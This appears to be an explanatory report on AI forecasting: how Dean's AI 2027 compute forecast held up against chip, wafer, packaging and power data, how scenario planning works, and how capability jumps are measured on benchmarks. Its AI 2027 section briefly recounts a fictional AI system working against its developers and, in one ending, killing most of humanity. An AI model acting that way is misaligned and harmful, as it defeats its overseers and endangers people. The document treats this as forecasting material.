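### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean used a bottleneck model to look almost three years ahead. He split growth into two factors, chip efficiency and chip production.

Chip efficiency here means performance per unit area of silicon. Dean expected Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, to perform six times as many operations as the H100 with 2.4 times the silicon. That is a 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency over three years, or about 1.35-fold per year, which matched the historical trend.

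For production, he assumed that packaging and HBM would be the bottlenecks. He expected raw capacity for both to double each year, although TSMC planned to expand packaging more slowly and SK Hynix projected that HBM demand would grow only by a factor of 1.6 a year. He then divided both growth factors by 1.2, because newer chips are harder to package and taller memory stacks are harder to make, which gave a factor of about 1.65 a year for each.

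Multiplying the two factors gives 1.35 × 1.65 = 2.23, which Dean rounded to 2.25. At that rate, 10 million H100e in March 2025 would grow to about 93 million by December 2027. Dean's figure is 100 million, partly because he expected AI to help design better chips in 2027.

| Dean's forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon made (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
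| Performance for the same area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| New compute (millions of H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |

The bottom row is the product of the two above it, with some rounding. Production contributes more of the growth than efficiency does. Efficiency is the more certain of the two because chip designers announce their plans years ahead.

### How the forecast compares with chip sales

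According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, and the compute added in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. The other Epoch AI figures in this table follow from these three figures.

| Millions of H100e | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2024 | 5 | about 5 |
| Added in 2025 | 11 | about 13 |
| Stock at end of 2024 | 8.5 | about 7 |
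| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 | about 20 |

Dean's forecast of the 2025 compute stock was very good, at about 10% too low, though two offsetting errors make it look slightly better than it was. He started from a larger stock than Epoch AI, partly because he included 2 million H100e from before 2023, and he expected slower growth. His figure for new compute in 2025 was about 17% too low. Neither shortfall is large compared with the uncertainty in the data, since most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction. Dean also published in April 2025, when a quarter of the year was already over.

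Dean's error for 2025 seems to come from dividing by 1.2 to allow for harder manufacturing. Average CoWoS capacity in 2025 was about 2.1 times that of 2024, close to the doubling he predicted before that adjustment. Growth of 2.1 times in packaging and 1.35 times in efficiency would give 2.8 times as much new compute, which is near the 2.7 times that Epoch AI found.

Epoch AI finds that the compute added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin chips ship in volume. If the 2.5-fold trend held throughout 2026, chipmakers would add about 33 million H100e that year and the total stock would reach about 53 million. Dean forecast an addition of 25 million and a stock of 40 million.

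Individual suppliers can grow much less smoothly than this. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million H100e. Dean estimates that the whole world produced that much compute in 2023. The number of TPUs rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the growth came from a switch to a more powerful model, so counting chips would have missed much of the increase.

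Dean's forecast for the leading company also looks accurate. He expected it to use an average of 1 million H100e during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, which implies an average of roughly 0.9 to 1.1 million, depending on how steadily it grew. For 2026, Dean expected an average of 4 million. Epoch AI thinks another year of fourfold growth is likely, which would give OpenAI about 7 million by December and an average for the year close to Dean's forecast.

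### The wafer shortage of 2026

Dean's forecast was clearly wrong about logic wafers, which he wrote were "very unlikely" to be the bottleneck for AI chips over the next three years. Eleven months later, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, called TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity one of the biggest constraints on AI compute, if not the biggest. It also reported that memory was scarce and that the packaging constraint was easing.

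Dean's reasoning was sensible given the numbers he had. TSMC made about 2.5 million wafers on its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes in 2023, enough for some 70 million working chips the size of an H100. AI accelerators used about 3% of that capacity. He argued that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it should need no more than about 40% of the 2023 capacity by 2027. Four doublings of 3% give 48%, but his table lists 25 million H100-sized chips in 2027, which is 36% of 70 million.

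His forecast of AI's share of wafers was accurate for the first two years. If wafer capacity grew 15% a year, as he expected, his table implies that AI would use about 7% of the combined capacity in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Epoch AI's revised estimates are 7.1% and about 10%.

Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that AI will take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures do not decisively refute Dean's 40% ceiling, because they cover the 3-nanometre process alone and include the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI servers, whereas the ceiling covered only AI accelerators, across the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes together.

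These figures can be compared very roughly. In the last quarter of 2025, 3-nanometre wafers made up 41% of TSMC's combined 3- and 5-nanometre output. If that proportion stayed the same, 86% of 3-nanometre output would be about 35% of the combined total in 2027. AI chips made on the 5-nanometre process would add to this, as would any increase in the 3-nanometre proportion. The combined share could well exceed 40%, though probably not by much, and excluding the networking chips and ordinary processors might bring it back below 40%.

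The ceiling may turn out to be about right, even though wafers became scarce. The main problem is that Dean treated 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre capacity as one pool. A spare 5-nanometre line cannot make a chip designed for 3 nanometres, and in 2026 Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their newest chips to the 3-nanometre process at about the same time. Dean knew that Rubin would probably use the newer process, but his calculation didn't account for it.

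He also relied on reports that the lines sometimes ran at as little as 70% of capacity. By 2026 phones and computers were using all the 3-nanometre capacity that AI did not, and Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run the lines at above 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of the year. When the lines are full, whether AI can get more wafers depends on how many TSMC's other customers will give up and how quickly TSMC can build, so AI's current share is no longer a guide. TSMC had been slow to expand. The AI build-out began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

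Phone makers might give up many of their wafers. Higher memory prices make phones more expensive, which reduces demand for them, and TSMC favours AI customers, whose chips sell for more. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips. At Dean's estimate of six H100e per Rubin, that is about 4 million H100e, or a sixth of the new compute he forecast for the year. Designers would still have to find memory and packaging for the extra chips.

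This also explains how Dean could be wrong about the bottleneck without overestimating total compute. If AI chip designers can partly buy their way out of a wafer shortage, the shortage mainly hurts phone makers. It would slow AI more as AI's share of wafers approached 100%, and AI's share of HBM is already close to that. Dean did expect wafer supply to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year, but only after 2027.

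Analysts still disagreed about which input was scarcest in 2026. Chiam and colleagues ranked logic as the scarcest, while Epoch AI expected HBM to remain the bottleneck through 2027 and the logic shortage to become more serious over the following years. Memory makers have less reason than before to fix the HBM shortage, because higher prices have made ordinary memory about as profitable as HBM. Weak phone sales would free only a little production. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free memory equal to only about 3% of world demand.

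Some of the disagreement may be inevitable, because suppliers try not to build more than their customers can use. TSMC, for example, plans its packaging around the logic wafers it expects to have. If every supplier does this, several inputs will run short at about the same time, and small differences will determine which is scarcest. By July 2026, four months after Chiam and colleagues described the packaging constraint as easing, TSMC's chief executive was complaining that packaging limited his customers.

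### Packaging capacity in 2027

Forecasts of packaging for 2027 are easy to misread because some refer to capacity at the end of the year, others to total output over the year, and some are rumours. Analysts whose figures Epoch AI collected estimate capacity at 90,000–110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports "market chatter" that it will reach at least 200,000 a month at some point in 2027. That would about double capacity within a year, and TSMC has not confirmed it.

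Chen's article contains firmer evidence about the timing. In July 2026 the makers of packaging equipment were still waiting for TSMC to decide who would get its orders, and delivery took at least seven to nine months. Machines ordered in August would arrive between March and May 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would still need to install them. If the rumour is correct, most of the new capacity will probably come in the second half of 2027.

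The timing of TSMC's expansion matters as much as its final capacity. The method that reproduced Epoch AI's 2025 estimate gives about 960,000 wafers for chips sold in 2026, assuming capacity is 100,000 wafers a month at the end of that year. Extending the method into 2027 gives different totals depending on how TSMC expands. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Assumed capacity in 2027 | Wafers for chips sold in 2027 | Growth from 2026 |
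|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 160,000 a month by December | 1.4 million | 1.5 times |
| Rises steadily to 200,000 a month by December | 1.6 million | 1.7 times |
| Rises steadily to 200,000 a month by June, then stays there | 1.9 million | 2.0 times |

The last two rows both fit the rumour, but they differ by almost 300,000 wafers, which is half the packaging used for chips sold in 2025.

Confusing year-end capacity with the annual total can also make a shortage look like a surplus. Suppose an analyst predicts that customers will want 1.8 million wafers for chips sold in 2027 (an invented figure), or 150,000 a month. If TSMC's year-end capacity is 200,000 a month, it seems to have a quarter of that capacity to spare. But if capacity rises steadily through the year, TSMC can package only 1.6 million wafers in time, over a tenth less than customers want.

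### Power

Dean forecast the power AI data centres would need by multiplying the stock of compute by the power each H100e requires, including cooling and other equipment. His forecast was 15 gigawatts in 2025, 29 in 2026 and 62 in 2027. Power grows more slowly than compute in his forecast because newer chips perform more operations per unit of energy, which he estimated improves by a factor of 1.26 each year.

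The 2025 figure was probably too low. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for an estimated 1.74 million H100e, or about 1.1 kilowatts each, whereas Dean's totals imply about 0.8. At OpenAI's ratio, the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 would have needed about 17 gigawatts, and all 20 million that chipmakers had sold would have needed about 22. The comparison is rough because companies use different chips and because Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chip count from its power capacity. But it suggests that Dean underestimated the power each chip needs by more than he underestimated total compute.

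Dean's estimate of 29 gigawatts for 2026 can be checked only loosely. In July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the power that AI compute draws at "tens of gigawatts", comparable to New York state. That range includes 29 gigawatts, but also 20 and 50.

His forecast for the leading company, about 10 gigawatts by December 2027, is close to OpenAI's internal plan for "low double-digit" gigawatts that year. But OpenAI's plan is a target, and the company would have to expand more than fivefold in two years to reach either figure. Some outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which would be about halfway to 10 gigawatts.

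These are all forecasts of how much power AI will need. A bottleneck model also requires a forecast of how much power utilities and data-centre builders can supply. Dean puts AI's needs at about 3.5% of total US generating capacity, but power connections and equipment at particular sites are more likely to be the limit than the national total. The evidence to 2026 is mildly reassuring. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, which is faster than the growth of new compute worldwide. Chiam and colleagues list power among the constraints of earlier years and consider chips the tighter limit in 2026.

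### How far ahead the model works

A bottleneck model's forecast for the next one or two quarters is close to a measurement, because most of the chips that will be sold next quarter are already in packaging. The main risks to a forecast this short are a sudden export rule and miscounts of company inventories.

For forecasts about a year ahead, equipment delivery times limit the range of possible supply. A packaging line that TSMC has not ordered by spring will add little to that year's output. Dean's 17% error for new compute in 2025 is a reasonable guide to the accuracy a careful forecaster can achieve over this period, although a single year is weak evidence and he had already seen the first quarter.

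At a two-year horizon, cleanroom space limits chip production, because TSMC cannot install more 3-nanometre equipment until it builds more cleanrooms. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years. The cleanroom limit gives forecasters a fairly firm ceiling on the total number of wafers. AI's share is much harder to predict, because it depends on phone sales, memory prices and which customers TSMC chooses to supply. The bottleneck itself was unpredictable over an even shorter period, since Dean's claim about wafers held true for less than a year.

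It is too early to judge the forecast of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. To reach it from Epoch AI's figures for 2025, the industry would need to add twice as much compute in 2026 as in 2025, then double that amount in 2027. Packaging should allow that, because even the slowest expansion in the table for 2027, combined with a 1.35-fold annual gain in chip efficiency, would bring the stock to about 110 million. The outcome depends on whether the industry can find enough HBM, 3-nanometre wafers and power to match.

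## Scenarios as a way of forecasting

A bottleneck model produces one figure for each year, and a single wrong assumption can make that figure wrong. Forecasters can instead describe several possible futures, each based on different assumptions. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* defines scenario planning as a set of methods for evaluating strategies when the future is uncertain. It recommends these methods for AI because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods have produced reliable predictions.

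The modern practice began in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Herman Kahn wrote out ways in which a nuclear war might start and escalate, so that planners could think about a kind of war nobody had fought. The oil company Shell took up the method around 1970. Its planner Pierre Wack presented managers with a scenario in which oil-producing countries held back output and prices jumped. Prices then roughly quadrupled in late 1973 and early 1974. Wack later wrote that Shell reacted faster than its rivals because its managers had already thought through such a price rise. This is the best-known success of scenario planning, though the account comes from Wack, who ran the exercise. Both traditions continue in work on AI, where the Centre for Future Generations lists recent RAND and Shell scenarios among the models for its own.

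### Three uses

People write scenarios to explore what could happen, to test plans, or to state what they think is most likely. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for British policymakers, serves the first two purposes. The office stresses that the scenarios are not predictions and that the real future will mix elements of all five. Each scenario assumes no new UK government policy, so that departments can add their own policies and see how they would fare.

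AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The group, which also wrote AI 2027, thinks many proposals for handling advanced AI fail this test.

*AI 2027* belongs to the third kind, since its stated goal was predictive accuracy. In July 2026 the same team, the AI Futures Project, published another long scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It is a recommendation, so it is closer to a target than a forecast.

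How to judge a scenario depends on whether its writer meant it to test a plan or to describe what is most likely. A chip-factory stoppage with a 5% chance of happening is useful for testing a plan, even though it probably won't occur. Planners who prepare for the stoppage haven't made a mistake if it never happens.

### How to build a set

The British method has four stages. In 2023 the office, with more than 70 experts, chose five drivers that were important and highly uncertain, including AI capability, safety and geopolitics. It then gave each driver two plausible extremes for 2030, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Next it checked every extreme against every other and removed the incoherent combinations, leaving 13. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the office wrote a full narrative for each.

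The 2026 edition separates job losses from adoption, which brings the number of drivers to six, and scores each from 1 to 5. The narratives describe what a set of scores would mean. In "Slow Burn", for example, capability scores 1 because compute and data limits slow progress after 2028. Investment falls, start-ups collapse, and developers turn to selling products based on the models they already have.

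The experts voted for variety, so the number of scenarios of each type doesn't indicate how likely that type is. In the 2026 set, AI progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one, but nobody at the office has endorsed 40%, 40% and 20% as the probabilities of those outcomes.

A compute forecast can use the same steps and add probabilities. This invented case starts from a world stock of 20 million H100e and has two drivers, memory supply and the risk of a disruption.

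| Scenario | Growth in a year | Probability | Stock after a year (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory supply keeps up | 2.25x | 70% | 45 |
| Memory falls short | 1.6x | 25% | 32 |
| Disruption halts production | 1.1x | 5% | 22 |

The most likely growth figure is 2.25x, but the mean is 0.70 × 2.25 + 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.05 × 1.1 = 2.03x, or about 41 million H100e. The mean is lower because both other scenarios have lower growth. An investor with many such bets would want the mean, but a laboratory deciding whether it can train a particular model needs to know that there is a 30% chance of far less compute than in the main scenario.

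The last step is to name early signs, which are observations more likely in one scenario than in another. Suppose memory makers normally order equipment by spring, and the chance of no orders by then is 10% if supply will keep up, 70% if it will fall short and 10% if there will be a disruption. If spring comes without orders, the probabilities become 28%, 70% and 2%, and the mean falls to 1.77x. A shortfall is now more likely than supply keeping up, which reverses their earlier ranking, but this example has no early sign of a disruption.

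### What detail does to probability

Each event added to a scenario lowers its probability or, at best, leaves it unchanged. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely, the probability that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A reader could agree with each step and still be wrong to expect the whole scenario.

The steps in a well-made scenario usually depend on each other, which makes the whole story more likely. If the first step is 90% likely and each of nine later steps is 98% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story has about a 75% chance. But a story can never be more likely than its least likely step. For example, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says in episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, that he and his co-authors forced themselves to choose specific goals for their fictional AI system. He recalls giving that choice a probability of perhaps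 10% or 20%.

However, a scenario's outcome can be much more probable than the scenario itself, because other sequences of events may produce the same outcome. In one ending of AI 2027, an AI system kills most people with a biological weapon. Lifland thinks that once AI systems with the wrong goals run everything, disaster follows one way or another. To refute the ending, a critic would therefore need to dispute the earlier claim that such systems will come to run everything, not just the use of a biological weapon.

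Lifland also describes the opposite trap, in which a scenario made of the likeliest event at each step can be unrealistically calm. If there is a 3% chance each month of some drastic event, the likeliest outcome for any single month is that nothing drastic happens. A scenario that follows the likeliest outcome every month for two years therefore has no drastic events, although the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. Lifland suspects that AI 2027 had too few surprises, but admits that every strange event would have given critics more to attack.

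### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* tells a story period by period from mid-2025, with each period's events following from earlier ones. The team wrote the periods in order until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. In 2027, AI systems begin to speed up AI research substantially, and the team warns that this part is much less predictable. They thought that year's progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

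The story splits into two endings after OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI system is working against them, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, they carry on, and AI systems kill most of humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, they switch to a safer design, which works, though the characters could not have been confident that it would.

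Lifland and his co-authors considered the race ending more likely. He told AXRP that they added the other ending partly to show what success would require, and partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were. They also tried to write a good ending in which the technical problem took more than two or three months' delay to solve, but they could not find a version they thought realistic, because it needed too much cooperation between governments.

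The year in the title of AI 2027 caused more confusion than the endings. AI 2027 says in its first footnote that the scenario shows "something like our mode" and that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors had somewhat later medians. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. They can be many years apart when the probability is spread over a long period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen in 2027.

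AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the actual median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work.

| Median date for AGI | January 2024 (first draft begins) | April 2025 (publication) | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 | End of 2030 |
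| Eli Lifland | 2038 | 2031 | Start of 2035 |

The scenario started from Kokotajlo's median forecast and was out of date by the time it appeared. The authors left the dates unchanged because moving the story to 2028 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Detailed scenarios are harder to update than models, since revising a plot takes months rather than the seconds needed to change a number.

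When the team published a new model in December 2025, the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared its results with the old modal year as if they were the same kind of figure. Several also treated a default setting on the model's website, based on Lifland's estimates, as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo had moved his median back by two to three years. Measuring from 2027 makes the change look larger, and makes him look as if he were retreating from a confident prediction of that year. The team accepts some of the blame, since it had not displayed the old medians or the new mode prominently. It added a note about the mode to the scenario's introduction in November 2025, seven months after publication.

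### Official scenarios without a main path

Governments and international bodies have mostly avoided naming a most likely future. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes four scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review for governments, presents the same four, according to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

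Hobbs and colleagues make each scenario concrete with a rule for how the time horizon grows. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. For software tasks, this had been doubling about every seven months. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could complete 26-minute tasks with 80% success. Applying each rule to that starting point gives rough time horizons for mid-2030.

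| Scenario | Rule | Time horizon in mid-2030 (80% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | About 50 minutes |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 12 hours |
| Progress continues | A doubling every seven months | About 145 hours |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month |

The range is very wide, and the rules are partly guesswork. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. The accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, and in 2034 if it came only 3% faster.

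These paths are hard to tell apart early on. After two years the accelerating path would be only about 1.5 times as high as the steady one, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. The first new evidence also fell outside the range of the scenarios. GPT-5's time horizon at 50% success was 217 minutes, so one more doubling would bring it to just over seven hours. The Government Office for Science reports that by February 2026, the month the paper appeared, the best measured figure was already about 12 hours. That was above the plateau in the stalling scenario and ahead of where the other three rules would have put it after six months. One reading on such long tasks is weak evidence, and a plateau could still begin at a higher level. But scenarios that cover a wide range of outcomes for 2030 can still cover too narrow a range for the next year.

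Because the scenarios have no probabilities, nobody can give them a Brier score, and a minister with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on preparing for each without an estimate of how likely it is. The expectations of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, though all of them thought a wide range was plausible. Even rough weights with a warning attached would probably have been more useful than none.

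### Do scenarios sharpen judgement or distort it?

The AI Futures Project argues that writing out a whole future makes people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. Its failed attempts at a more robust good ending illustrate this, because the authors discovered the obstacle only when they tried to write the plot. Saffron Huang, who works on the societal effects of AI, objects in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that a smooth story hides which claims the authors stand behind. She also thinks it fixes readers' attention on one possible future, even when the authors say their uncertainty is huge.

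Psychologists have found evidence for both effects. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people asked to explain an outcome gave more reasons if they treated it as certain than if they treated it as merely possible. This supports the claim about noticing, although a longer list of reasons isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker reported that working through several scenarios tended to widen people's ranges for uncertain quantities. This is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow.

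The evidence of distortion is stronger. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports a study that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran in 1982 with 115 participants at a conference of forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a suspension would follow. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to believe. John Carroll found in 1978 that merely imagining one candidate winning the 1976 US presidential election raised people's estimates of his chances.

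Adding more scenarios does not necessarily fix this. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios for the future of Canada and other countries. They raised their estimates for so many of the possibilities that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The more open-minded experts, who otherwise had better forecasting records, were more susceptible to this error.

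On the other hand, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who explained one outcome became less biased towards it if they then explained a plausible alternative. AI 2027 has two endings, but superhuman AI arrives in 2027 in both, so the alternative could reduce readers' overconfidence about whether humanity survives but not about when superhuman AI arrives. The British and OECD sets of scenarios vary the pace of progress, but their readers are more likely to make the error Tetlock found, of believing a little too much in every scenario.

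Making the probabilities add up to 100% corrects that error, at least arithmetically, and requires the writer to publish probabilities. Attaching dated numbers to the story similarly addresses Huang's complaint about hidden claims. AI 2027 includes many such numbers, which let its team later estimate that events were moving at about 70–90% of the predicted pace, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

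## What counts as a capability jump, and how one is forecast

Saying that events are moving at 70–90% of AI 2027's pace describes progress as a speed, but capability can also jump well ahead of its earlier trend. Laboratories and journalists announce jumps at most major releases, so forecasters need a way to check these claims.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, developed a measure while looking for abrupt advances in the history of technology. The method, set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, converts an advance into years of earlier progress and subtracts the time that actually passed:

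size of jump = (new score − last score) ÷ (earlier progress per year) − years since last score

In AI Impacts' example, a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

Subtracting the elapsed time prevents a long gap between releases from looking like a jump. If a laboratory releases nothing for a year and then delivers exactly a year's progress, the new model will look impressive beside the old one, but the jump is zero.

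A faster trend differs from a jump because the extra progress continues. AI Impacts usually starts a new trend at the third point, once two advances in a row have beaten the old rate. Jumps and faster trends can occur together. A new superconducting material in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the earlier trend in maximum working temperature, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Forecasts that assumed a return to the old rate would have been too low every year afterwards.

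The formula also requires an earlier trend, and both scores must come from the same test under the same conditions. AI Impacts does not calculate a jump for a data point with fewer than two before it. It calls a jump robust only if a researcher judges that the earlier data formed a clear trend and the new point clearly departed from it.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applied this method to 38 trends and found ten events that produced robust jumps of more than a century. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the true frequency is probably lower. They found no jump of even ten years in the two AI examples, which were the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that many people remember as the start of modern AI. For AlexNet, they had only two years of earlier competition results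 for comparison.

Ten years ahead of trend is too high a threshold for current AI. A model only six months ahead could disrupt a chipmaker's or a government's plans, so the formula is more useful here than AI Impacts' categories.

### Reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

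In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. It scored 135.8, 5.8 points above the previous record, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet twelve weeks earlier. The size of the jump depends heavily on which earlier rate of progress it is compared with. These calculations use the scores and trend lines Epoch AI published in September 2026.

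| Earlier pace | Points a year | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Record scores from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.7 years |
| Record scores from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 0.3 years |
| Epoch AI's fitted line for non-reasoning models | about 6 | 0.5 years |

The first row includes almost a year in which no model clearly beat GPT-4, which makes the earlier pace look slow. The second starts when models began setting records again and covers only four months. The third is the most stable, but nobody could have drawn that line in September 2024, because five of the ten models it uses came out after o1-preview.

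The score is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, which would give a jump of 0.5 to 2.9 years at the first row's pace.

Epoch AI also publishes a 90% prediction range around each line, which gives a less subjective test of whether a jump is robust. When o1-preview came out, its score was within the range for non-reasoning models, which had an upper limit of about 137.7. The full o1 model, released three months later in December 2024, was a clearer but less famous jump. It scored 142.7, when the trend line was at 134.3 and the range's upper limit was 139.2, which put it 1.3 years ahead of the old trend.

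Epoch AI finds that record scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Its trend line for reasoning models started 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models in September 2024, a one-off gain equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026, the faster trend had widened the gap by another 13 or 14 points, almost three times the initial jump.

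GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is an example of an on-trend model. Epoch AI scored it at 167. Epoch's trend line, fitted to data from two days before the release, gave 165.3 for the release date, with a range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra was about six weeks ahead of the trend, which is well within the normal scatter.

### One model, several verdicts

Astra looks like a much bigger advance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places AI systems in unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently they learn to solve them. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, reported a best score of 0.5% when it launched the test in March 2026. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

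OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a different score, 99.9%. Both scores are genuine results from the same model, but they come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for all developers. The other harness was specific to the provider, and Live Science reports that rival developers could not use it. Comparing 99.9% with the launch score therefore includes 37 points that came from changing the test setup.

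Even the like-for-like rise is hard to convert into years of progress. That would require dividing it by an earlier rate of improvement, which can't be calculated because there were no results before March 2026. Models released between March and September had also already made part of the gain.

Percentage scores also make progress look more sudden than it is. In its maths index, Epoch AI assumes that a model's chance of answering a question follows an S-shaped curve, which is flat while the question is far too hard and steep once the model's ability is close to the question's difficulty. Suppose a model starts with a 0.5% chance of solving a puzzle and its odds triple every month. Its chance would be about 12% after three months and 79% after six, even though the odds grew at a constant rate.

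| Months after launch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% | 12% | 29% | 55% |

The odds in this example grow at a constant rate, without a jump, but most of the visible gain comes in the last two months. The real rise on ARC-AGI-3 is about what constant growth in the odds would give. A steep rise in a percentage is therefore weak evidence of a jump in the underlying ability, though this does not prove that progress was steady.

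Astra's other results varied just as much. It performed about as well as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. On the company's knowledge test, however, its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, while its accuracy rose by only four points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained five points on the Intelligence Index in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The update raised the index score more than the new generation had, so version numbers are a poor guide to capability jumps.

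This is partly because laboratories train for some skills more than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards correct results, because computers can check the answers automatically. It found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a modest change.

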